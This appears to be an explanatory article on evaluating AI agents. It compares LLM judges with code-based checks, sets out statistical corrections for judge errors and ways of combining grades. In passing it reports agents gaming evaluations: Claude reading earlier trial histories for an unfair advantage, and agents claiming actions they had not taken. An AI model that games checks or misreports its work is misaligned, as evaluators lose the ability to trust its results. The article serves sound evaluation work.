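Without the expected calls, the judges beat the baseline by only 2 to 4 points on hard requests and by even less on easy ones. This was partly because the prompt told the judges to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, alignment on hard requests rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents and by at most 1 point for the others. Because of the full-marks default, judges without the expected calls mostly gave the same high score, so they matched each other 93% of the time, compared with 79% when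 they had the calls.

The expected calls helped five of the six judges on hard requests, where it is difficult to work out what the user needs, but made four of the six worse on easy requests. Across all three difficulty levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.9 points and GPT-5.4 lost 1.5.

Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to judges that relied too heavily on the expected calls and penalised harmless differences in order. But the program also penalises differences in order, so this can't be the whole explanation. The paper's examples of Gemini 2.5 Pro show the opposite error, in which the judge is too generous. In one, a user asks whether a cloud computing bill will exceed the budget, and the agent's first call needs a forecast that the agent hasn't yet obtained. Gemini took off marks for the missing forecast when it graded without the expected calls. With them, it gave full marks for order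 on the grounds that the two tools could run in any sequence. The paper's examples were selected because the judge was too generous, so they don't show how common each error is.

A further test gave the judges a wrong reference, taken from a different request. On the hard requests answered by Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with the right reference, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. If Gemini had been comparing the agent's calls with the reference line by line, the wrong one should have made most correct calls look like errors, and alignment should have fallen sharply. It seems more likely that having any reference at all changed how Gemini graded. QwQ-32B's results on these requests were nearly the same in all three conditions, so the test reveals little about that judge.

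Other changes to the judges had small or inconsistent effects. Turning reasoning on or off changed QwQ-32B's alignment by at most 0.3 points. Asking another judge to score each point separately, instead of writing a free-text assessment, raised its alignment by about 5 to 6 points. In a second test, however, the benefit was smaller and disappeared on hard requests.

A judge can disagree with the program and still be right. In one record, an agent had to calculate how unusual a payment was in its timing and in its amount, and then combine the two results. It did the first two calculations in the opposite order from the expected list. The program gave it 0.33 for order, although neither calculation depends on the other, while QwQ-32B gave it full marks. Some of the apparent judge errors in this study are therefore due to the program's strict formula.

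### Turning the reference into specific questions

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* also gives the judge the expected result, but as a list of short statements called grading notes. One note for an airline task is "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N." The judge reads the transcript and decides on each note separately, and the final verdict is the majority over several runs. If a note requires a tool call that isn't in the transcript, the prompt says the judge must mark the note as unmet, even if the agent convincingly claims to have done the action.

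The judge was GPT-4.1, the same model that passed nine of the 11 forbidden writes in Im's study. With grading notes, its agreement with a human rater here reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, although those figures count ambiguous cases as agreement. The two studies used different trials and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can judge poorly whether an agent succeeded and still judge fairly well whether it took a specific action, such as canceling a particular reservation.

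The notes have gaps that a database comparison doesn't. For the tasks from ToolSandbox, an earlier benchmark, the notes list only events that must happen, not those that must not. An agent that sends the right message but also deletes a contact would satisfy every note. The judge also can't detect a change, or a missing change, that the transcript doesn't reveal. If a tool reports a successful refund but the system never saves it, the judge will accept the refund.

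*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of grader on the same trials. In its 258 tasks, the agent must take information from photographs, charts or screenshots and act on it with tools, for example by adding the right products to a shopping cart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the transcript, including the tool results, and judges whether the agent completed the task, followed instructions, used tools properly, avoided side effects and gave accurate information. A trial passes only if it meets all five criteria. Separately, a program compares the changes in the stored data with the expected changes and gives partial credit.

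Three experts independently labelled 100 of the trials, with an average kappa of 0.78 between pairs. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on 86% of these trials, for a kappa of 0.71. It passed two of the 56 trials that the experts marked as failures and failed 12 of the 44 they marked as successes. It therefore understates how often agents succeed, unlike the judges of web tasks in 2025. Ma and colleagues treat its completion rates as lower bounds for this reason. Each task has written completion criteria, and the version of the goal used for grading replaces vague references such as "the one in the picture" with concrete values. These details probably explain some of the judge's accuracy, though the study didn't test the judge without them.

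The program and the judge can rank agents differently. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had the best score for stored data, at 0.865, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.848. But according to the judge, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 48.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 41.5%. The two graders treat small mistakes differently. One wrong digit in an otherwise correct calendar entry lowers the data score only slightly, but the judge fails the whole trial. Either ranking could be useful, depending on whether somebody will correct small mistakes afterwards.

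### What pushes a grader towards passing or failing

The write check has only one condition. In Im's sample, it failed only 3% of the successes but passed half of the failures. Database scoring, which requires every stored value to match, passed far fewer failures but failed a fifth of the successes. Adding conditions to a code-based check catches more mistakes, but it also creates more ways to reject a valid result that the designers didn't foresee, which is why exact text matching and overly specific software tests also tend to produce false fails.

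The same arithmetic applies to a judge with several criteria. Suppose a trial has to meet five criteria, and the judge wrongly marks a met criterion as unmet 5% of the time, with independent errors. A fully successful trial then passes with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%, so the judge fails 23% of good trials. A bad trial, by contrast, fails if the judge notices any one of its faults. The judge in Ma and colleagues' study had this pattern of errors, failing 27% of successful trials and passing 4% of unsuccessful ones. Real errors are rarely independent, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

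How a judge handles incomplete evidence also matters. The judges in Verma and colleagues' study were told to give full marks by default, and they were too generous to weak agents. The judge in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* had to treat a missing tool call as a failure. Im's judge had the customer's instructions and the conversation but no statement of the correct result. If a customer asks for a cancellation and gets one, a judge with only that information has little reason to fail the trial. A stronger model may apply its own standard instead, which can be too strict.

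A disagreement between the two kinds of grader is therefore informative, but it doesn't show which grader is right. Im's figures allow a rough estimate of how often each was right in the airline and retail trials. In 43% of all trials, database scoring failed an attempt that the GPT-4.1 mini judge passed. By the annotators' labels, database scoring wrongly failed about 11% of all trials, so at most about a quarter of the disputed attempts were real successes, and database scoring was right to fail the rest.

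Both graders can also be wrong about the same trial. The two agreed on a pass in 53% of the trials. Database scoring wrongly passed about 7% of all trials, and the judge must have passed nearly all of these too, because it hardly ever failed a trial that database scoring had passed. So about one in eight of the trials that both graders passed was a failure according to the annotators.

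## How can a success rate be corrected for the judge's errors?

An LLM judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of how often an agent succeeds, because the judge passes some failures and fails some successes. If people have labelled a sample of trials, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge makes each mistake and correct the pass rate.

### The correction formula

Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of true failures that it catches. Let $\theta$ be the agent's true success rate and $p$ the share of trials that the judge passes. The judge's passes consist of the successes it recognises and the failures it misses:

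$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's J statistic. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

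People checked the airline's judge on 100 labelled trials and found a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30, so J is 0.25. If the judge passes 90% of one agent's trials, the corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.30 − 1)/0.25, or 80%. If it passes 85% of another agent's trials, the corrected rate is 60%. A 5-point gap in the judge's scores therefore corresponds to a true gap of 20 points.

This judge would pass 70% of the trials of an agent that always failed and 95% of the trials of one that always succeeded, so its expected pass rate for any agent lies between those two figures. It overstates true success rates below about 93% and understates those above. If it passed only 65% of an agent's trials, the corrected rate would be negative, which would mean that the judge's error rates are different on these trials or that chance has distorted the numbers.

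With an accurate judge, the correction is often small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, and the correction changed a raw rate of about 20% by less than one percentage point. But by the same formula, a raw rate of 5% would become about 2%, because false positives make up much of a low raw rate.

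The formula is useless if the judge finds no defects, because the corrected defect rate is then zero or less, whatever the judge's measured error rates. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge found no defects in a batch of work by transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The paper also warns against mixing units. For example, an evaluator can't use the number of defect types a judge recognises to correct the share of faulty turns.

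### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

Dividing by 0.25 multiplies the sampling error by four. If the airline's judge passes 90% of 1,000 independent trials, the 95% interval for that pass rate is about ±1.9 points. The correction widens the interval to ±7.4 points, even if the airline knows the judge's error rates exactly.

It doesn't know them exactly, since the specificity rests on only 20 labelled failures. At the ends of its 95% interval, 15% and 52%, the corrected success rate would be 50% and 89%. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in one standard error:

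$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials that only the judge graded, $q_0$ is the specificity, $q_1$ is the sensitivity, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. For the airline, this gives an interval of about ±23 points around the corrected 80%. Having the judge grade a million trials instead of 1,000 would only narrow it to ±22 points, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the labelled trials.

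In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged trials and 200 labelled ones, a version of this interval adjusted for small samples contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling more successes or more failures, depending on which contribute more to the uncertainty. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows which trials are failures before labelling them.

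When the judge is more accurate, the corrected rate depends less on which labelled trials are used to estimate its errors. The Universal Verifier's pass rate for Fara-7B is 37.9%. It becomes 55% with the error rates from Rosset and colleagues' first set of labelled web trials and 49% with those from their second. The pass rate from WebVoyager's judge is 74.6%, which becomes 95% with the first set and 52% with the second, assuming that the judge ran on GPT-4o.

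### Error rates that differ between agents

The labelled trials don't need to contain the same share of successes as the new ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by comparing the formula with its own method, which translates judge scores into expected human scores. When successes made up 30% or 70% of the labelled data, the paper's method was off by 14 points. The formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points.

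The judge's sensitivity and specificity have to stay the same across agents. Suppose the airline's judge catches 50% of the second agent's failures instead of 30%, perhaps because that agent's mistakes are more obvious. The agent's observed success rate of 85% then becomes (0.85 + 0.50 − 1)/0.45, or 78%. The first agent's corrected rate is still 80%, so the true gap is 2 points. An airline that applied one pair of error rates to both agents would have calculated a gap of 20 points.

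This problem is likely to arise with agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even if a judge doesn't know which agent it is grading, its errors can vary with the length of the transcript, the type of task, the number of tool calls and the kind of failure, all of which differ between agents. Using the web trials from AgentRewardBench, the paper estimated a judge's error rates on all agents but one and used them to correct the success rate of the agent left out. The errors in the corrected rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) extends the argument to successive versions of one agent, since each release changes what the judge has to assess.

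*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error in a comparison grows in proportion to 1/J when evaluators use the same judge error rates for both models but the true rates differ. Fiedler had judges mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to MMLU-Pro exam questions, which have known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

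| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this false conclusion, but the interval was too wide to be useful. In mathematics, the two values of J were not significantly different, yet the shared correction still produced a gap when the true gap was close to zero. A non-significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that sharing error rates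 is safe.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels, but it doesn't divide by J. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the human one on a labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the remaining trials. Let $\bar{y}$ be the share of labelled trials that people pass, $\hat{p}_L$ the share of the same trials that the judge passes, and $\hat{p}_U$ the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled trials. Then

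$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = \hat{p}_U + (\bar{y} - \hat{p}_L)$$

Suppose the judge passes 88% of 1,000 unlabelled trials. On the 100 labelled trials, it passed 90% and people passed 80%, so its pass rate was 10 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 10 points from 88% gives an estimated success rate of 78%.

A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

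$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_U - \hat{p}_L)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For this judge, the best weight is about 0.4, which gives an estimated success rate of 79%. The next table compares the methods on these numbers.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
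|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | 88% | ±2 points |
| Correction formula | 72% | ±28 points |
| PPI | 78% | ±8.3 points |
| PPI++ | 79% | ±7.4 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 80% | ±7.8 points |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but it estimates the wrong quantity. This judge is too weak to help much, so the correction formula does much worse than using the human labels alone, and even PPI++ barely improves on them.

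Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the votes as labels, about 40 to 50 per pair of models, and had GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. Those from the correction formula were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out few possible win rates.

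PPI has stricter requirements, though, because the labels must come from a random sample of the trials under evaluation. The airline's judge is 10 points too generous when 20% of trials are failures, but would be 32.5 points too generous if half of them were. An evaluator who labelled a set that was half failures and subtracted 32.5 points from everyday results would badly understate the agent's success rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason.

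PPI also needs separate labels for each agent. Fiedler shows that if an evaluator reuses one agent's labels for another, the weight that keeps the estimate unbiased is 1/J, which turns PPI++ back into the correction formula. Even with the formula, the evaluator has to label some of each agent's trials to find out whether the error rates match, so it saves fewer labels than it appears to. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

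Judges' scores can need correcting even when they agree well with human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six LLM judges on 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. On 30 essays per topic, the judges' weighted kappa with trained raters was 0.66, usually called "substantial". A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' own scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. After a PPI correction based on the 120 labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of labels, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time, the expected rate.

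In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was very high, around 0.80 to 0.90. This is likely because even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when the judge makes little random error. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time.

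### How many human labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If people label $N_{\text{lab}}$ of $N$ trials, PPI++ makes those labels worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

labels without a judge. For the airline, $\rho^2$ is 0.11, so its 100 labels do the work of 111. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and makes each label count for roughly one and a half. At 0.6, each label counts for about 2.3. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the trouble. The absolute savings can be modest even with a decent judge. With 30 labels, 300 judged trials and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of 17 labels.

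The correction formula reduces the need for human labels only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the formula can give a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone, even with unlimited judged trials. At 90%, it does so only for agents that succeed between 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chatbots was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

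*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when a judge's accuracy is no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. The gain can't exceed $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so no statistical method can use such a judge to more than double the value of the human labels, however many trials it grades. Intuitively, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures, so its verdicts give limited information about those failures.

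Doubling is the best case, and Dorner and colleagues found in experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers that the possible gain was often well below a factor of two. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. The airline's judge is right on 82% of trials and the airline's agent succeeds on 80%, so the theoretical ceiling is slightly above two, but the actual gain is 1.11.

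The limit doesn't apply when checking the work is much easier than doing it. A judge that has a reference answer or can query the final database may well be right more often than the agent succeeds, and could then reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The limit matters most for the strongest agents on open-ended work, where the judge has no such aid and expert labels cost the most.

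### What to report, and when to check again

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for reporting judge-based scores, and they overlap considerably. For the airline's agent, a report that follows them could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, prompt and settings, and what the judge reads |
| Raw result | Passed 88% of 1,000 unlabelled trials |
| Human labels | 100 trials drawn at random from this agent's work; two raters, who then settled their disagreements |
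| Judge's errors on this agent | Passed 76 of 80 successes (95%, interval 88–98%) and caught 6 of 20 failures (30%, interval 15–52%) |
| Corrected result | 79% by PPI++, interval 72–87%, covering uncertainty from both the judged and the labelled trials |
| Value of the labels | Equivalent to 111 labels without a judge |

If the airline runs several trials per task, it must also compute the interval over tasks. Comparing two agents requires the judge's error rates for each agent and the difference in J, with an interval for that difference. When J is low or differs between the agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable number.

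The table needs labels that the airline did not use to improve the judge's prompt, or the correction will be too small. Arawjo applies this rule even to informal changes, such as rewording an instruction after looking at a few disagreements.

A new judge model, a reworded prompt or a change in what the judge reads can alter the judge's error rates. The airline can check for this with little effort by running the new judge on the trials that people have already labelled. Regrading old trials from time to time also helps to explain a sudden change in scores. If the verdicts on the old trials have shifted too, the judge has changed, though the agent may have changed as well.

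A new version of the agent takes more work to check, because nobody has labelled its trials. The old labels show how well the judge graded the old version, but the new one may fail in ways that are easier or harder for the judge to detect. Arawjo recommends 30 or more new labels per agent, with 15 as the minimum. Even 30 can be too few for a reliable agent, because a random sample of that size may contain only one or two failures.

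## How should one task be divided between code checks and a judge?

Correcting a judge's verdicts takes human labels, and if the judge is weak, the corrected rate may still be too uncertain to use. It therefore makes sense to use a judge only for what code can't decide. Anthropic recommends code-based checks where possible, judges where necessary or where flexibility helps, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. Many tasks need all three, so evaluators have to choose a grader for each requirement rather than for the whole task.

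### Four questions about each requirement

Can recorded state decide it? The amount of a refund is in the tool log, but no record holds the clarity of an explanation.

The division depends partly on whether someone could write a reference for the code to check against with reasonable effort. The rule "No refund above $100" covers every request, but checking for exactly the right amount requires the price, the discounts and the returns policy for each order.

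If two experts would reach different verdicts on a requirement, one of them will disagree with any grader's verdict, so the evaluator should reword the requirement before choosing a grader.

| Recorded state decides it? | Reference affordable? | Experts agree? | Suggested grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Code-based check |
| Yes | No | Yes | Judge that can query the records, plus a simple rule against the worst mistakes |
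| No | Yes | Yes | Judge with a rubric or reference answer, tested against people |
| No | No | Yes | Experts on a sample, and a judge for the rest only if it matches them |
| Either | Either | No, even after rewording | A person with the authority to decide |

How strict a grader should be depends on how much a false pass costs compared with a false fail. Suppose a shop screens 1,000 refunds, 100 of which are wrong. A strict grader passes 5% of the wrong refunds and rejects 20% of the right ones, which makes 5 false passes and 180 false fails. A lenient grader passes 50% of the wrong ones and rejects 3% of the right ones, which makes 50 false passes and 27 false fails. If a false pass costs $100 and a false fail costs $2 of somebody's time, the strict grader's mistakes cost $860 and the lenient grader's cost $5,054. For a requirement such as polite wording, where a missed fault might cost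 only $1, the same error rates would cost $365 with the strict grader and $104 with the lenient one, so the lenient grader would be better.

### A refund request

In the refund example from Anthropic's guide, the customer is frustrated and the agent may refund up to $100. Suppose the shop also accepts returns only within 30 days, unless there is a good reason for an exception.

| Requirement | Evidence | Would experts agree? | Costlier mistake | Grader |
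|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity verified before the refund | Tool log | Yes | False pass | Code |
| Refund within the limit | Tool log | Yes | False pass | Code |
| Refund recorded on the right order, and nothing else changed | Database | Yes | False pass | Code |
| Explanation clear and tone suitable | Conversation | Usually, with a rubric | Neither by much | Judge |
| Exception to the 30 days justified | Conversation and order history | Often not | False pass | Person |

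The rules about identity and the limit take little work to check because they are the same for every customer. But the program has to confirm that the agent verified the person whose order it refunded, and it has to add up all the refunds on an order, since two payments of $60 would each pass a $100 limit. The database check takes more work because someone has to write down the expected entry for each test.

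The judge grades specific qualities of the reply, not whether the agent handled the whole request well. In Anthropic's example, the rubric covers empathy, clarity, and whether the agent based its reply on the policy text it had retrieved, so the judge's prompt needs to include that text. The prompt should also include the recorded refund, so that the judge can flag a friendly message that gives the wrong amount.

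Code can also reduce the person's work by comparing the dates and sending only the refunds outside the 30 days to a manager. If managers keep approving refunds for parcels that arrived late, the shop can add that reason to the policy, and code can then check the delivery date.

Running the code-based checks first saves money, because a trial that fails one may not need a judge. A developer who wants to know why agents fail may prefer to run every grader anyway.

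### Combining the grades

Anthropic lists three ways to combine several grades into one result and doesn't recommend one over the others. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or use a hybrid of the two.

In a weighted total, strengths can offset even unacceptable faults. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids. The total could rank a charming agent that pays the refund above one that correctly refuses but is rude and explains the refusal only moderately well.

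| Requirement | Points available | Charming agent, forbidden refund | Curt agent, correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No forbidden refund | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Explanation clear | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Tone suitable | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 65 |

With a pass mark of 70, the agent that issued the forbidden refund passes and the other one fails. Giving more weight to the rule against that refund can fix this, but only a few requirements can be weighted heavily enough. An agent that fails one requirement can still earn all the other points, so it is certain to fail the task only if that requirement is worth more than 100 minus the pass mark, or 30 points here. At most three requirements can each be worth more than 30 points.

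Subtracting points has a similar weakness. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test of long professional projects, gives some criteria negative weights and keeps the final score between 0 and 100. A deduction lowers the score more than a missed credit does, but good work elsewhere can still outweigh it unless the deduction is very large.

If every requirement must pass, both agents fail. This rule keeps a trial with a forbidden refund from passing, but it treats rudeness as equally serious, and one wrong verdict from the judge can fail a good trial. It also does little to distinguish weak agents. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of coding tasks, four of the models earned full credit in only 1.0 to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have made them look almost the same.

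The hybrid makes some requirements mandatory and scores quality only if the agent meets them. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, uses this formula for tasks with a single request:

$$\text{score} = G \times \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $G$ is 1 if every mandatory requirement passes and 0 otherwise, $v_i$ is 1 if the trial meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the shop makes the requirements on identity and the forbidden refund mandatory, scores quality on the other two, and allows partial credit. The charming agent gets 0 and the curt one gets 15 out of 50, or 0.30.

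*KWBench* (2026), a test of knowledge work, gives 0.40 for meeting all the mandatory criteria, then up to 0.35 for useful additions and 0.25 for ideal ones. It argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm even if it is well written, so partial credit would reward fluent writing. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent writes instructions for a milling machine. The agent scores zero if the tool would collide with something, no matter how closely the simulated part matches the design.

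Some designs cap the score instead of setting it to zero. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* limits the score, for example to 0.60, when a change lacks an essential property. It gives zero only for breaches that a project's maintainers would never accept, whatever the change's other merits, such as altering the project's own tests. Only 14 of its 100 released tasks have such a rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) caps the weighted average at the lowest score among the critical checks. Its check on the final state counts as critical only when it detects a failure, such as a booking the agent should have refused.

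A false fail does more harm on a mandatory check, because it wipes out the whole score. To limit this, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ranks failures as critical, process or administrative. Only an administrative failure, such as an unexpected file format, can be overturned. Even then, the task must not have required the expected format, the values must match the reference, and the agent must not have misrepresented its work.

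*Bank-World*, by contrast, never lets its judge overrule a code-based check tied to a criterion. In the guide *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, alokrm gives the same advice for all mandatory checks. This rule seems right for forbidden refunds, since most of the judges in Im's study passed more than half of the forbidden writes. But code also rejects valid work, so a person should be able to review appeals.

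The hybrid is the best of these rules for the refund task. The shop should still publish the separate results with the combined score, because an agent could score zero either because it issued a forbidden refund or because it crashed before it verified anyone.

### What Anthropic and Hugging Face advise

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published its own guide in November 2026. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) urge builders to start from public tasks and tools and to spend their effort on domain expertise and validation. A Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes the guide's worked example, in which a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse light-scattering measurements of graphene. The agent must fit a curve to each peak in the data and report a ratio that indicates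 how many defects the sample has.

The guide describes an attempt to fool its own grader with a script that read off the heights of the peaks without fitting anything. The script got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide then added checks on the fitted values for each peak. Six models later ran three times on each task. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 trials. It left no result file in 11 of these and produced a wrong fit in only two. This difference was visible in the transcripts but not in the score alone.

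The two guides agree on most practical points. Both recommend grading the state or files that the agent leaves behind instead of its claims, running a reference solution to confirm that a task is solvable, and reading transcripts before trusting a score. The Hugging Face guide puts more emphasis on openness. It accepts that test questions may need to stay private, but says evaluators should publish how they grade.

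Neither guide tests its advice by comparing different ways of dividing a task. The graphene example has only eight synthetic tasks, and its grader is a test script, so it provides no evidence about judges. Anthropic's evidence is its own and its customers' experience, including the faulty grading of CORE-Bench. Anthropic also mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, which found that tests could require a script to be in a particular place that the instructions hadn't specified.

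Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* adds a case of misleading passes. An Anthropic engineer found what looked like a large improvement in a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation software. After the engineer fixed the defect, most of the improvement disappeared.

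### When the path matters

Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. Its refund example also requires calls to the tools that verify identity and send a confirmation, which is consistent with the advice if those steps are requirements in themselves. Tasks usually don't require a fixed sequence of tool calls.

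A step needs its own check when skipping or adding it leaves no trace in the result. For example, the database looks the same after a refund whether or not the agent verified the customer, and whether or not it read another customer's address along the way. An agent's steps can also mean that a correct result doesn't show it can do the task. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier trials, which the software had failed to clear.

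The check can still leave the agent some freedom. In a hypothetical case from alokrm, an agent has to cancel a subscription. It may look up the subscription directly or find it in a list of the customer's subscriptions, but before cancelling, it must have evidence that this same subscription is eligible.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid inspecting an agent's steps by requiring it to submit more of its results. For example, the graphene task's grader began to check the fitted peaks, which the shortcut script had never produced.

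Detecting other faults in conduct, such as misstating a policy, usually takes a judge. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to look for such faults in τ-bench trials that the benchmark had passed. The agents ran on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. A success counted only if the agent also respected the customer's wishes, answered the customer's questions, followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately and claimed only actions it had taken. Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one of these conditions. Under these conditions, the share of tasks that an agent passed in all four trials fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the models' ranking changed.

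These figures depend on the judge. If it wrongly reported a breach of each condition 5% of the time, it could fail about 26% of faultless trials, which is close to the bottom of the 27–78% range. GPT-5 also judged its own trials. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and found real faults, with a different pattern for each model, but also contradictory scoring and accidental successes caused by the simulated customer. Hidden breaches are evidently common, though their exact share is uncertain. It would be safer to make a condition mandatory only after people have measured how often the judge reports it wrongly.

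### Live services

Once the refund agent serves real customers, nobody has written the correct result for each request. Anthropic points out that monitoring a live service shows how people actually use the agent, but that the signals are noisy and there is no correct answer to compare them with. Problems also reach customers before the company notices them.

Code can still check rules that don't depend on a reference answer. For every refund, a program can check that the customer's identity was verified, that the amount was within the limit and no more than the customer paid, and that the refund wasn't a duplicate. The company can then report breaches per 1,000 refunds, along with failed tool calls and the share of customers who contact it again about the same order. It can also build the limit into the refund tool to prevent refunds over the limit rather than only count them.

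A judge can grade explanations and tone on a random sample of conversations. People should review the cases in which the rules and the judge disagree, because at least one of the two must be wrong if both are assessing the same thing. But they also need a sample of the cases in which both pass. Suppose the rules and the judge each decide whether the agent handled the request correctly in 500 conversations:

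| Rules and judge | Conversations | Reviewed by people | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Both fail | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Both pass | 400 | 80 | 4 | 20 |

The estimated failure rate is 78 out of 500, or 15.6%. Without the sample of shared passes, the company would have counted 58 failures and reported 11.6%. The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only four failures among 80 passes. The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate among shared passes is 2 to 12%, so they could include between 8 and 49 failures.

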